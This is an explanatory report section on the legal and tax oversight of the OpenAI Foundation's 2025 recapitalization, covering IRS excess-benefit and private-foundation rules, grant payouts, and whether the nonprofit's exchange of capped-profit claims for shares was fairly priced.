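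Relators are a safer way to add enforcement because the attorney general can refuse permission to a rival and keep control of the case. They are most useful when the state agrees with a complaint but lacks the money to pursue it. They help much less when critics think the attorney general made a mistake, since Bonta, for example, would be unlikely to authorize a private suit against a deal he had just negotiated.

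Allowing individual directors to sue avoids that problem without allowing the general public to sue. A director already has a duty to the charity and access to its records, and under California's rule can sue without the support of a board majority or the attorney general's permission. If that rule applies to the OpenAI Foundation, as the January 2026 ruling suggests, either of the two directors who do not sit on the company's board could sue alone.

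## What can the tax authorities do?

The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, tax insiders who took too much from it, and apply much stricter rules if the charity fails a test of where its money comes from. The IRS cannot block a conversion. For the OpenAI Foundation, the stricter rules would matter most, because they could force it to give up control of OpenAI and to pay out more than $8 billion a year, compared with the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025.

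### What the exemption forbids

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts organizations that operate for charitable purposes, and two of its conditions matter for a conversion. Under the ban on private inurement, insiders such as directors, executives and founders may not take any of the charity's earnings beyond fair pay. The ban on private benefit also covers outsiders, including investors, but allows benefits that are a minor by-product of charitable work. For example, the IRS has accepted that a charity may clean up a public lake even though this benefits people who own houses on the shore.

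A charity that controls a company can't transfer assets to it, or otherwise benefit its investors, for less than fair market value, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024). The price test in tax law is therefore much the same as in state charity law, but the IRS has a cruder remedy. If the Foundation accepted too few shares in October 2025, the IRS could treat the shortfall as a private benefit to the other shareholders, for which the penalty is loss of the Foundation's tax exemption.

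Revoking the Foundation's tax exemption would mainly hurt the Foundation itself. The PBC is already a taxable company, and investors who had paid too little would keep their shares. But the Foundation would owe the 21% federal corporate tax on its gains. If it sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, the bill could reach $2.1 billion. In 1996 Congress created a penalty that falls on insiders instead of the charity.

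### Taxes on insiders

Section 4958 taxes insiders who get more from a deal with a charity than they give in return. The tax is based on the difference, called the "excess benefit". The insiders, called "disqualified persons", include anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, as well as their close relatives and companies they control.

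Suppose a charity sells its president shares worth $10 million for $6 million. The excess benefit is $4 million.

- The president owes the government 25% of that, or $1 million, and must repay the charity $4 million plus interest.
- A president who doesn't repay in time owes a further 200%, or $8 million.
- Directors who knowingly approved the sale owe 10%, but no more than $20,000 between them.

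The taxes go to the US Treasury. The charity gains only from the repayment, which the 200% tax exists to force.

Section 4958 bases the tax on the insider's gain rather than the charity's loss, so it works well against a crooked sale to one person but poorly against an underpriced recapitalization. If the 2025 deal left the Foundation $10 billion short, an insider who held 1% of the shares the Foundation didn't own would have gained $100 million and would owe $25 million in the first round of tax. Most of the remaining $9.9 billion would have gone to investors and ordinary employees, who wouldn't owe the tax unless they had substantial influence over the charity.

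The IRS could try to show that Microsoft had such influence. Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job when the board dismissed him in 2023, and Aprill and colleagues noted that it was then due to get a nonvoting observer at the nonprofit's board meetings. But Microsoft would have a good defense, because it never had a vote on the board.

Pay at the PBC could also trigger the tax. The regulations count benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, and they define control as more than half of the stock, by vote or by value. On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the OpenAI nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had a controlled entity under a related rule with a similar threshold. Since then the Foundation has received the Class N shares, which elect the whole board of the PBC. The IRS could now argue that the Foundation holds most of the vote even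 though it owns only about a quarter of the company. If that argument succeeded, inflated pay for an insider at the PBC might count as an excess benefit.

The same return, which Altman signed, reported no excess-benefit transactions in 2024. That answer is the charity's own judgment, which no one outside the IRS can check.

### How an appraisal protects the board

A charity's board can make a price harder for the IRS to challenge by approving it carefully. Under the regulations, a price is presumed fair if directors with no conflict of interest approved it, relied on suitable evidence of value before they decided, and recorded their reasons at the time. Independent appraisals and offers from open bidding both count as suitable evidence. The IRS can overcome the presumption only by producing enough evidence to discredit the evidence the board relied on.

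This presumption would not have helped in the Health Net buyout, because the buyers dominated the board. It might well protect honest directors who relied on an appraisal that turned out to be much too low. In the OpenAI case, it would shift attention from the price to who approved the recapitalization and what they had read.

The IRS lost its best-known attempt to tax a conversion, even without a presumption to overcome. In *Caracci v. Commissioner*, a Mississippi family had moved its nonprofit home-health agencies into companies it owned, which took on the agencies' debts. The IRS demanded more than $250 million in taxes. In 2002 the US Tax Court put the excess benefit at about $5 million, and in 2006 a federal appeals court threw out the tax altogether, finding that the loss-making agencies had been worth less than their debts.

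After that defeat, the IRS would have reason to hesitate to base a case on the disputed value of an AI developer, particularly in a deal that two attorneys general had reviewed without objecting.

### Sharing a business with investors

Tax law also governs how a charity may run a business alongside people who want a profit. Jones writes that tax lawmakers refused to allow private investment in charitable work until 1998, when they gave in to nonprofit hospitals that needed capital. But in 1980 the Tax Court had already let a nonprofit theater sell investors a share in a play. The IRS's Revenue Ruling 98-15 was the first to spell out what happens when a charity puts its whole business into a joint venture.

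The ruling compared two imaginary hospitals. Each moved into a company it co-owned with a for-profit partner and split the profits in proportion to ownership. One hospital kept its exemption because it chose three of the company's five directors and the company's documents put the community's health ahead of profit. The other lost its exemption because it chose only half the directors, the documents contained no such priority, and the partner's affiliate ran the hospital.

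Jones points out that under this ruling a charity only has to prove that the venture would "better serve" the public, not that it needs the investors. He adds that in practice there was no limit on how much profit OpenAI's nonprofit might have distributed to investors.

Courts have also focused on control. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), the Tax Court denied an exemption to a nonprofit that co-owned a surgery center in California. The nonprofit had half the votes, but its for-profit partner's affiliate managed the center, and the court concluded that the nonprofit had given up effective control.

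*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003) was a closer case. A Texas charity had put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit hospital chain. The charity owned slightly less than half of the partnership and appointed half of the board. The appeals court said it would presume that a charity that keeps control is mainly pursuing its exempt purpose, and it sent the case to trial to decide whether St. David's had kept control. The jury found for the charity.

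A charity that shares a venture with a company can keep enough control to stay tax-exempt by reserving only the decisions closest to its mission. In Revenue Ruling 2004-51, which Aprill and colleagues discuss, a university and a video-training company each owned half of a venture that taught teachers, and each chose half of its board. The university alone approved the curriculum, the instructors and the standards for passing, and the IRS let the university keep its exemption.

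The Foundation's power over safety decisions looks a lot like the university's power over the curriculum. But teacher training was an insubstantial part of what the university did, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee, and most of the achievements OpenAI listed in its 2024 return happened inside the company. These included early research on the video model Sora and free access to the reasoning model o1-mini.

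#### Does tax law require the Foundation to keep control?

The joint-venture rulings probably don't apply to OpenAI's PBC, because they cover businesses taxed as partnerships and the PBC is a corporation. Tax law treats a charity as carrying on its partnership's activities itself, but a charity can usually own shares in a corporation without being responsible for everything the corporation does. Aprill and colleagues concluded that the 2004 ruling did not bind OpenAI's earlier structure either, partly because the lower company had chosen to be taxed as a corporation, though OpenAI followed the ruling's guidance anyway.

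If the Foundation lost control, though, it would have to rely on other charitable work to justify its exemption. Under a 1964 IRS ruling, a charity's program should be "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources, but the ruling sets no percentage. A foundation that held very valuable shares but made only small grants and had no say over the company would have trouble meeting even that loose standard.

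### Public charity or private foundation?

US tax law treats every 501(c)(3) organization as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify because of what they do. Many others qualify because of who supports them, usually by getting at least a third of their support over five years from the public or the government. A gift from one private donor generally counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over that period. A charity whose public support is between 10% and a third can still qualify if other facts, such as a board that represents the community, weigh in its favor.

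"Support" includes gifts, interest and dividends, but not a rise in the value of shares or the gain from selling them. The Foundation's assets, which its latest tax filing valued at about $167 billion, therefore barely affect the calculation as long as the PBC pays no dividends. This means that a very rich charity can pass the test with fairly small donations.

Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that OpenAI's nonprofit is still a public charity, although some commentators speculated after the recapitalization that it had become a private foundation. The nonprofit's new name does not affect its status, since many public charities call themselves foundations.

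The best argument on the other side is that the Foundation's wealth comes almost entirely from one company, it spends its money on grants, and it attracts few gifts. According to its 2024 return, it received $4,433 in contributions and $686,838 in investment income that year, so less than 1% of its revenue came from donors. It would have failed the test on that year alone. The five-year period helps because the Foundation received about $5 million in contributions in 2023, but that money counts in full only if it came from enough donors or from other public charities.

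Congress adopted the private-foundation rules in 1969, partly because rich families were using foundations to keep control of companies while giving little away. A charity with few donors that controls one of the world's most valuable companies is close to what Congress was worried about. That is a good reason to change the law, but the present test measures where a charity's money comes from, so Aprill is probably right about the Foundation's current status.

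The Foundation may not remain a public charity. If the PBC began paying large dividends, the Foundation's investment income would far exceed its public support, and a charity that fails the public support test two years running generally becomes a private foundation. The Foundation could delay this by raising more from the public, or by selling shares instead of waiting for dividends.

### What the stricter class would mean

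| | Public charity | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a business (section 4943) | No general limit | Usually no more than 20% of the voting stock, including insiders' shares |
| Yearly payout (section 4942) | No minimum | About 5% of investment assets |
| Deals with insiders (section 4941) | Allowed at a fair price | Mostly banned, even at a fair price |

The limit on owning a business would cause the most trouble. The regulations measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N shares elect all of them, so the Foundation might hold 100% of the PBC's voting stock, five times the usual limit. It would probably have at least five years to get rid of the excess. After that, it would face a yearly tax of 10% on any excess it still held, followed by a 200% tax if it refused to sell.

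To comply with the rule, the Foundation would have to give up the control that California and Delaware had insisted it keep. The same rule pushed the Kirby foundation to sell its Alleghany shares in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

In 2018 Congress made an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting stock and receive all its profits for charity. The exception also requires that most of the foundation's directors not be directors or officers of the company, a separation the two attorneys general did not require. The Foundation would not qualify, because investors own most of the PBC and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sat on the PBC's board in October 2026.

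The Foundation's one serious defense would be that the ownership limit doesn't apply to a business related to a foundation's charitable purpose. OpenAI says the PBC has the same mission as the Foundation, but the IRS could reply that selling chatbot subscriptions is an ordinary business whatever the company's mission. If the defense worked, the shares might also be excluded from the payout calculation, since the 5% applies to investments and not to property used directly for charity. Reclassification might then not release the billions of dollars in grants that some critics hope for.

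The ban on self-dealing would stop most sales, loans and leases between the Foundation and its directors, large donors or companies they control. It can also cover deals made by a business the Foundation controls. But it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Cerebras would count as an insider only if people such as Altman and Greg Brockman together held more than 35% of its votes, which seems unlikely.

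Foundations that control big companies are more common in Europe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes comparisons between the OpenAI Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of several blockbuster diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Critics of OpenAI replied that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

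### How much the Foundation gives away

OpenAI's nonprofit spent much less after its business moved into a company. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings reported by Fortune (2026). It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

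Nearly all of the 2025 money seems to have come from one program for community groups. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025, followed by another $9.5 million, and set aside $50 million more for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

The OpenAI Foundation then made larger promises. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, the economic effects of AI, AI safety and community programs (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Part of that counts toward an earlier $25 billion commitment. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

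| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A full year's payout at 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Long-term commitment | $25 billion | 15% |

The 2025 grants can fairly be compared only with a payout for 65 days, because the Foundation held its new shares for only the last 65 days of the year. At 5% a year, the payout on $167 billion for that period is about $1.5 billion. A private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay it. The Foundation has approved about two-thirds of that amount but has paid out much less.

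The gap becomes much wider after that. At the same share price, a private foundation would have to pay out $8.35 billion for 2026 by the end of 2027. The $25 billion commitment would cover about three years of payouts at that rate, but OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle a timetable for it.

The Foundation has a reasonable excuse for starting slowly. Most of its wealth is in shares of a private company, so it can't spend billions of dollars without first finding buyers for some of them. In March 2026, it was also still hiring the people who would run its main programs. If it tried to spend $8 billion with a staff that new, it would probably waste a lot of the money.

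Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity told the Chronicle that the OpenAI Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent. One grant is modest evidence against her view. PICO California, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, was selected to receive $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond the ordinary tax rules, and it plans to keep campaigning.

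The coalition also wants the Foundation to diversify, in case the value of AI companies collapses. Public charities face no federal limit on how much they can keep in a single company, so the directors decide whether to diversify, and the attorneys general can step in if that decision breaches the directors' duties.

### Would the IRS act?

The public can't tell whether the IRS has investigated OpenAI. Federal law makes tax information confidential, and the agency can't normally confirm that it is auditing a particular charity. Anyone can read a charity's annual return, but not the questions the IRS asks about it.

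The returns were little help in judging the conversion in advance. OpenAI's nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024, when it controlled a company that investors had valued at $157 billion. An official sorting charities by reported assets would have overlooked it. The 2025 return does not have this problem, but it became public more than a year after the deal closed.

The IRS rarely audits charities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the IRS had examined about 0.7% of charities in 2013, a lower rate than for individuals or companies. That figure is old, but the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's workforce had shrunk by about a quarter since January. The country's largest charity is more likely than most to attract an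 audit, so the low average rate is less of a problem than finding enough people who can value an AI company.

The IRS also has less time than California's attorney general, who has ten years. It usually has three years from the filing of the charity's return to impose the section 4958 tax, or six if the return did not adequately disclose the transaction.

Cooperation between state and federal authorities would help, because the states know the deal and the IRS can tax the insiders. Since 2006 the IRS has been able to tell state charity officials when it proposes to revoke an exemption or impose certain penalties, and to share evidence that a charity may have broken state law. But states that receive this information must follow strict federal rules on storing and using it, which is a burden for an office with few staff. In 2014 the GAO recommended that the IRS explain more clearly how states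 could use what it shared. States can share information with the IRS more easily, so California and Delaware could send it evidence from their own reviews, subject to any promises of confidentiality.

### State tax agencies

State tax agencies have a smaller role. In California, the Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income taxes, decides whether a charity is exempt from them. It can withdraw the exemption, including when the attorney general reports that a charity has failed to register or file its reports. This gives the attorney general another way to press a charity that won't supply information, but as with federal revocation, the charity itself has to pay the resulting tax.

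In California, county assessors and the state's Board of Equalization handle property tax. The state exempts property that a charity owns and uses for charitable purposes, so buildings can become taxable again when a conversion transfers them to a company. The tax can be a significant cost for a hospital with a large campus. An AI developer has much less at stake, since most of its value is in software, staff and contracts.

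## Was the OpenAI nonprofit paid enough?

Outsiders can't give a firm answer, because OpenAI has not published the total of its investors' profit caps or the size of the warrant it gave the nonprofit. In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up a claim that would have paid only if OpenAI made enormous profits, and received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion. The shares are the better asset unless OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, in which case the old claim would have been worth more. Even a small chance of that can make the trade look poor.

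### What the nonprofit held before and after

The comparison below draws mainly on the November 2025 assessment by Not For Private Gain.

| | Before the recapitalization | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A capped stake, about 2% according to press reports from 2023 | 26% of the ordinary shares, with no cap |
| Profit above the investors' caps | All of it | No special claim |
| Further upside | None needed, since it already had the excess | A warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold |
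| Control | Managed the company | Appoints the directors and can overrule the company on safety |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |

The right to the excess profit was a residual claim, meaning its owner gets whatever is left after everyone else collects what they are due.

### When was the old claim worth more?

Let C be the total that investors could collect under their caps, and V the value that OpenAI eventually has available to distribute. Under the old structure investors came first, so the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. It now receives 0.26V. The old claim is worth more than the new one only when V is above C/0.74, which is about $1.35 trillion if C is $1 trillion.

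| Value to distribute (V) | Old claim, if C is $1 trillion | New shares (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

This leaves out the nonprofit's small capped stake, the warrant, and the effect of selling new shares, but it still shows how lopsided the trade is. The nonprofit can gain at most $260 billion, when V is exactly $1 trillion, while its possible loss has no upper limit.

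An average forecast therefore isn't enough to judge the price. Suppose V is expected to be $1 trillion on average. If V is certain to be $1 trillion, the old claim is worthless and the shares pay $260 billion. But the same average could come from a 90% chance of $500 billion and a 10% chance of $5.5 trillion. The shares would still pay $260 billion on average, but the old claim would pay an average of $450 billion. If only those two outcomes were possible, the nonprofit should have refused the exchange if it thought the chance of the larger one was above about 4%.

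#### What the caps may have added up to

The best-known cap, 100 times the investment, has little effect on the total. It applied to a first round of just over $100 million, so those investors could have collected a little over $10 billion. The University of Michigan, an early investor, put in $20 million, and Pignolet reported for The Detroit News that its stake may be worth $2 billion when OpenAI goes public. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so the estimate may simply be the old cap.

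Microsoft's larger investments had lower multiples but added much more to C. Its January 2023 deal had a cap of $60 billion, due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a goal of turning about $13 billion of investment into $92 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The $92 billion could be the sum of Microsoft's caps, but Bloomberg Law calls it a target. Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion when the recapitalization closed, and returns on them are not capped.

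According to evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, investors would collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any excess. If this amount, C, is $250 billion, the old claim and the new shares break even at only about $340 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at closing. If OpenAI had distributed that much, the old claim would have paid the nonprofit $250 billion, nearly twice as much as the new shares.

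That comparison probably makes the deal look worse than it was, because the caps were growing and it is unclear whether the $250 billion includes investors who joined in 2024 and 2025. If every cap rose by 20% a year, as Microsoft's did, $250 billion would pass $1 trillion after eight years and reach about $3.9 trillion after 15, which would put the break-even point at $5.2 trillion. So the old claim was most valuable if OpenAI made very large profits quickly, before the caps had grown.

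### The warrant

The only official account of the warrant is a few lines in *Our structure*, where OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price. The share price must rise more than tenfold, and the warrant expires after 15 years. The more the share price exceeds the set price at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI does not disclose the set price or the number of shares.

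A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies the whole company was worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to about $5 trillion. If the company issued new shares in the meantime, it would have to be worth more than that, because the test is based on the share price. The share price would have to grow by about 17% a year to rise tenfold in 15 years.

Not For Private Gain reads the condition as met if the share price rises tenfold at any point in the 15 years. OpenAI's reference to the price "at expiration" suggests a stricter test, under which the Foundation would get nothing if the shares rose twentyfold by 2035 but fell back to nine times their starting price by 2040.

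According to Obsolete, a person involved in the talks told The Information that the warrant might bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars in stock if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, because a right to buy shares at ten times the starting price is worth almost nothing when the price has only just passed that level. Either the Foundation can buy at a price below the milestone, or the source was imprecise.

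#### How much does it add?

If C is $1 trillion, the warrant can't make up for the lost claim. When OpenAI is worth between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion, the old claim is worth more than the shares and the warrant pays nothing. At $10 trillion, the shares are worth $6.4 trillion less than the old claim, and even a right to buy every share in the company at the $5 trillion price would yield only $5 trillion.

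The warrant looks better designed if the caps grew. With C at $3.9 trillion in 2040, the old claim would be worth more than the shares once the company was worth about $5.2 trillion, which is close to where the warrant starts to pay. The negotiators may have chosen the threshold for that reason, although OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it. But if the company were worth $10 trillion, the warrant would still have to cover about 70% of it to make up the difference between the old claim and the shares.

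The warrant probably covers much less than 70% of the company. On its tax return, the Foundation valued its rights to OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion as of the end of 2025. Under the standard formula for pricing options, with a 4% interest rate, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth about a fifth of the share's price if that price typically swings by 40% a year, and about half if it swings by 60%. The $26.8 billion would then correspond to a warrant over between 10% and 24% of the company. This rough estimate assumes that the rights on the tax return are the warrant, but it would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be 70%.

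Not For Private Gain objects instead that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee when it decides whether to release a model. The concern is reasonable, but the nonprofit's old claim had the same problem in a stronger form. The nonprofit would have received every extra dollar above the caps, and earlier profits were better for it because the caps were rising.

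### The competing figures

Several dollar figures for the nonprofit's holdings circulated in 2025 and 2026, and they measure different things.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | The reported stake under OpenAI's first plan, without control |
| February 2025 | $97.4 billion | A conditional cash offer for all the nonprofit's assets, including control |
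| October 2025 | About $130 billion | 26% of the shares at OpenAI's valuation, without the warrant or control |
| December 31, 2025 | $140.2 billion plus $26.8 billion | The shares and the rights to more shares, as valued for the tax return |

The nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations. The January figure amounted to between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. Before closing, OpenAI announced that the stake would exceed $100 billion, just above the Musk group's offer. OpenAI's soaring valuation explains only part of the final $130 billion, although the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, attributed all of it to the valuation. At the $500 billion valuation, 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger percentage added at least $35 billion.

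The year-end figures come from the tax return that The New York Times obtained, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the breakdown. These figures give the value of what the Foundation received, but they aren't enough to judge whether the exchange was fair, because the return has no comparable value for the claim the Foundation gave up.

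#### The Musk group's offer

On February 10, 2025, Elon Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent on behalf of xAI and several investment firms, which proposed to buy all the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion (Toberoff, 2025). The group expected to pay entirely in cash, and closing did not depend on borrowing the money.

But the letter did not commit the group to pay that price. The figure was based on a "limited review" of OpenAI's finances and assumed that the nonprofit had complete control of its subsidiaries. The buyers could withdraw if an audit and other checks did not satisfy them, and the final price depended on a contract not yet negotiated. The offer lapsed on May 10 at the latest.

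The closing value of the Foundation's shares was a third higher than this offer, and the Foundation also kept control. On those numbers the board was right to refuse, but OpenAI's valuation had risen a lot between February and October. When the group made its offer, investors had last valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and press reports said it was raising money at $340 billion. The offer was 62% of the first valuation and 29% of the second. At the $500 billion valuation, those percentages come to about $310 billion, more than double what the Foundation got, and $143 billion, which is close to what it got.

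#### Does a rejected offer set a minimum price?

A rejected offer is evidence of what an asset is worth, but it does not oblige the owner to get at least that much in a later deal. It deserves more weight if the buyer could and would have paid. In the Health Net conversion, rival bids helped show that the managers' price was far too low. The Musk group had wealthy members, but its offer had many conditions and came from a competitor that was suing OpenAI at the time.

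Delaware's *Oberly* case suggests a more precise test, because the court compared the price with the foundation's next best alternative. Under that test, a genuine offer that the nonprofit could lawfully accept would work much like a minimum price. OpenAI's board could answer that the rival's offer was never a real alternative, because selling a rival control of AGI development would have defeated the charity's purpose. Either way, the offer doesn't help much in judging the final deal, because the Foundation's shares were worth more.

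### Can control be priced?

A private buyer pays extra for control in order to choose managers and set strategy, while a charity holds control to protect its purpose. Fair market value assumes a willing seller, and a right that a charity may not lawfully sell has no ordinary market. The Musk group's $97.4 billion offer shows that investors would put a price on a package that included control, but the group did not specify in its letter how much was for control and how much for future profits.

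The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, Obsolete reported. At the closing valuation, that is $100 billion to $200 billion, which could be more than the Foundation's entire stake.

Mowshowitz's range would be the right starting point if the nonprofit had sold control outright, but it kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop unsafe releases. It gave up direct authority over most other decisions, and the company owed it only for that. If that authority were worth a quarter of full control, his range would imply a payment of $25 billion to $50 billion. No one has published an estimate of the real fraction, and reasonable estimates could differ widely. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory, which presumably implies that it had little to lose.

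The nonprofit's right to govern AGI is even harder to price. The right was valuable mainly because it let the nonprofit choose not to sell the technology at all, and no investor would pay for that.

### The case that the nonprofit was underpaid

Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Half of the company was worth $250 billion at closing, $120 billion more than the Foundation's stake. His main reason is that the nonprofit already held most of OpenAI's potential profits. He also writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI would have been worth well over $500 billion if the valuation had included the nonprofit's own interests.

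OpenAI's early statements support the critics. When the company introduced the caps in 2019, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Sam Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it. If the board took those forecasts seriously, it could not treat profits above the caps as a remote possibility.

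Lovely tried to estimate them in Obsolete. Using assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek, who has estimated the worldwide value of AGI in the quadrillions of dollars, he arrived at $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. If C is $1 trillion, the old claim would pay $29.9 trillion at that value and the new shares about $8 trillion. Few people would call this outcome likely, but a 1% chance of it was worth about $300 billion to the nonprofit under the old structure and $80 billion under the new one, so even a small probability has a large effect on the fair price.

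The critics' best evidence is that investors fought to remove the caps on their profits. The caps cost them nothing unless OpenAI does extremely well, so Lovely asks why they would bother if they saw no real chance of reaching them. Investors may also have wanted a simpler structure suited to a public offering, but they could have received ordinary shares and still left the nonprofit with a much larger percentage of the company.

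Another of the critics' arguments implies that the nonprofit was owed less. The economist Luigi Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. But if investors didn't mind the caps, they must have thought profits above them unlikely, and the nonprofit's claim was worth little. This objection is much weaker for later rounds. Microsoft's goal of $92 billion was only about seven times its investment, and a cap anywhere near that level would matter to any investor.

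### The case that the exchange was fair

The old claim had no value unless OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable companies, and it might have paid nothing for decades. The Foundation can start selling its shares now, although The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that much of their value exists only on paper. A charity that wants to pay for medical research this decade could sensibly prefer $130 billion in shares to a larger but far riskier sum later.

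New investment would also have made the nonprofit's old claim less valuable. Obsolete put OpenAI's projected cash needs at $115 billion through 2029. Raising that amount with returns capped at ten times the investment would have added $1.15 trillion to C, all of it payable before the nonprofit received any excess. Under the new structure, selling new shares at a fair price lowers the Foundation's percentage but not the value of its stake.

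OpenAI could also argue that it couldn't have raised enough money under the old structure, so the nonprofit's right to all the excess would have been worth little. SoftBank did approve the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment once the restructuring was settled. Lovely doubts that OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money, and no one can test that now. The argument also supports accepting some deal more strongly than it supports accepting this one. If OpenAI would have been worth $3 trillion under the old structure, with C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion. For a 26% stake to be worth that much, the company would have to be worth $7.7 trillion under the new structure.

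OpenAI's progress since the deal fits either view. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In the example with C at $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth $250 billion at that valuation and a full 26% stake $325 billion. The two would be worth the same at a valuation between the one OpenAI sought and the one it got. EconoTimes also reported that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. OpenAI could still become worth many trillions, but with results like these the nonprofit would have less reason to regret trading some of that potential gain for shares.

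On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Foundation got less than its old claim was worth, mainly because the reported caps were low compared with OpenAI's valuation at closing. Higher caps on the later investments could reverse that conclusion.

### What has OpenAI published about fairness?

OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI does not name the advisers, give their estimates of what either side of the exchange was worth, or say whether their fees depended on finding the exchange fair, as the fee of CareFirst's bank largely did. Nearly all the directors who approved the exchange were about to join the new company's board, although Altman reportedly took no shares in it, according to Transformer.

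The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among the three main aims of its review, for which it hired the investment bank Moelis. But none of the eight commitments in its announcement concerns the number of shares or the terms of the warrant, so the public can't tell whether the state improved the price or only checked it.

Not For Private Gain wrote that a full assessment was impossible without knowing the caps and the warrant's terms, and asked OpenAI to publish the warrant's economics immediately. It also sensibly proposed judging the price by valuing the nonprofit's old claim with the same financial projections that OpenAI gave its investors. That would stop the company from using optimistic forecasts to sell shares and cautious ones to compensate the charity.

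## Why do courts put different values on the same private company?

Courts reach different values partly because the law defines value differently in different kinds of cases. In a tax case, a judge looks for the price a hypothetical buyer would pay. In a Delaware appraisal case, the judge looks for the shareholder's portion of the value of the whole company, which can be much more. Experts using the same definition can also disagree widely, because a private company has no market price to check their estimates against and small changes in their assumptions can double the result. Elon Musk's expert estimated the wrongful gains from about $38 million of donations at up to $134 billion, and no court ever decided whether that estimate was right.

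### Four legal standards

| Standard | Where courts use it | What the judge has to decide | Discount for a small stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair market value | Tax cases and most sales by charities | The price a willing buyer and seller would agree on | Usually |
| Fair value | Delaware appraisal cases | The shareholder's portion of the whole business | No |
| Entire fairness | Deals in which insiders have an interest | Whether the negotiations and the price were fair | Depends on the deal |
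| Disgorgement | Lawsuits over wrongful gains | How much the wrongdoer gained from the wrong | Not relevant |

Fair market value under the tax regulations assumes a buyer and seller who both know the relevant facts, "neither being under any compulsion to buy or to sell" (quoted in Powell, 1961, *Estate Valuation*). The IRS's *Revenue Ruling 59-60* (1959) applies this standard to companies whose shares rarely trade. Under the ruling, an appraiser should consider factors such as the company's earnings, assets, past share sales and the prices of similar listed companies, but no general formula fits every case.

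Tax courts value a stake at what a hypothetical buyer would pay, so they allow discounts for whatever would put off a real one. A small stake is hard to resell and gives its owner no say over dividends or a sale of the company. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a federal appeals court also let the estate of Pauline Welch argue for a discount because the companies she partly owned would owe capital-gains tax if they sold their real estate.

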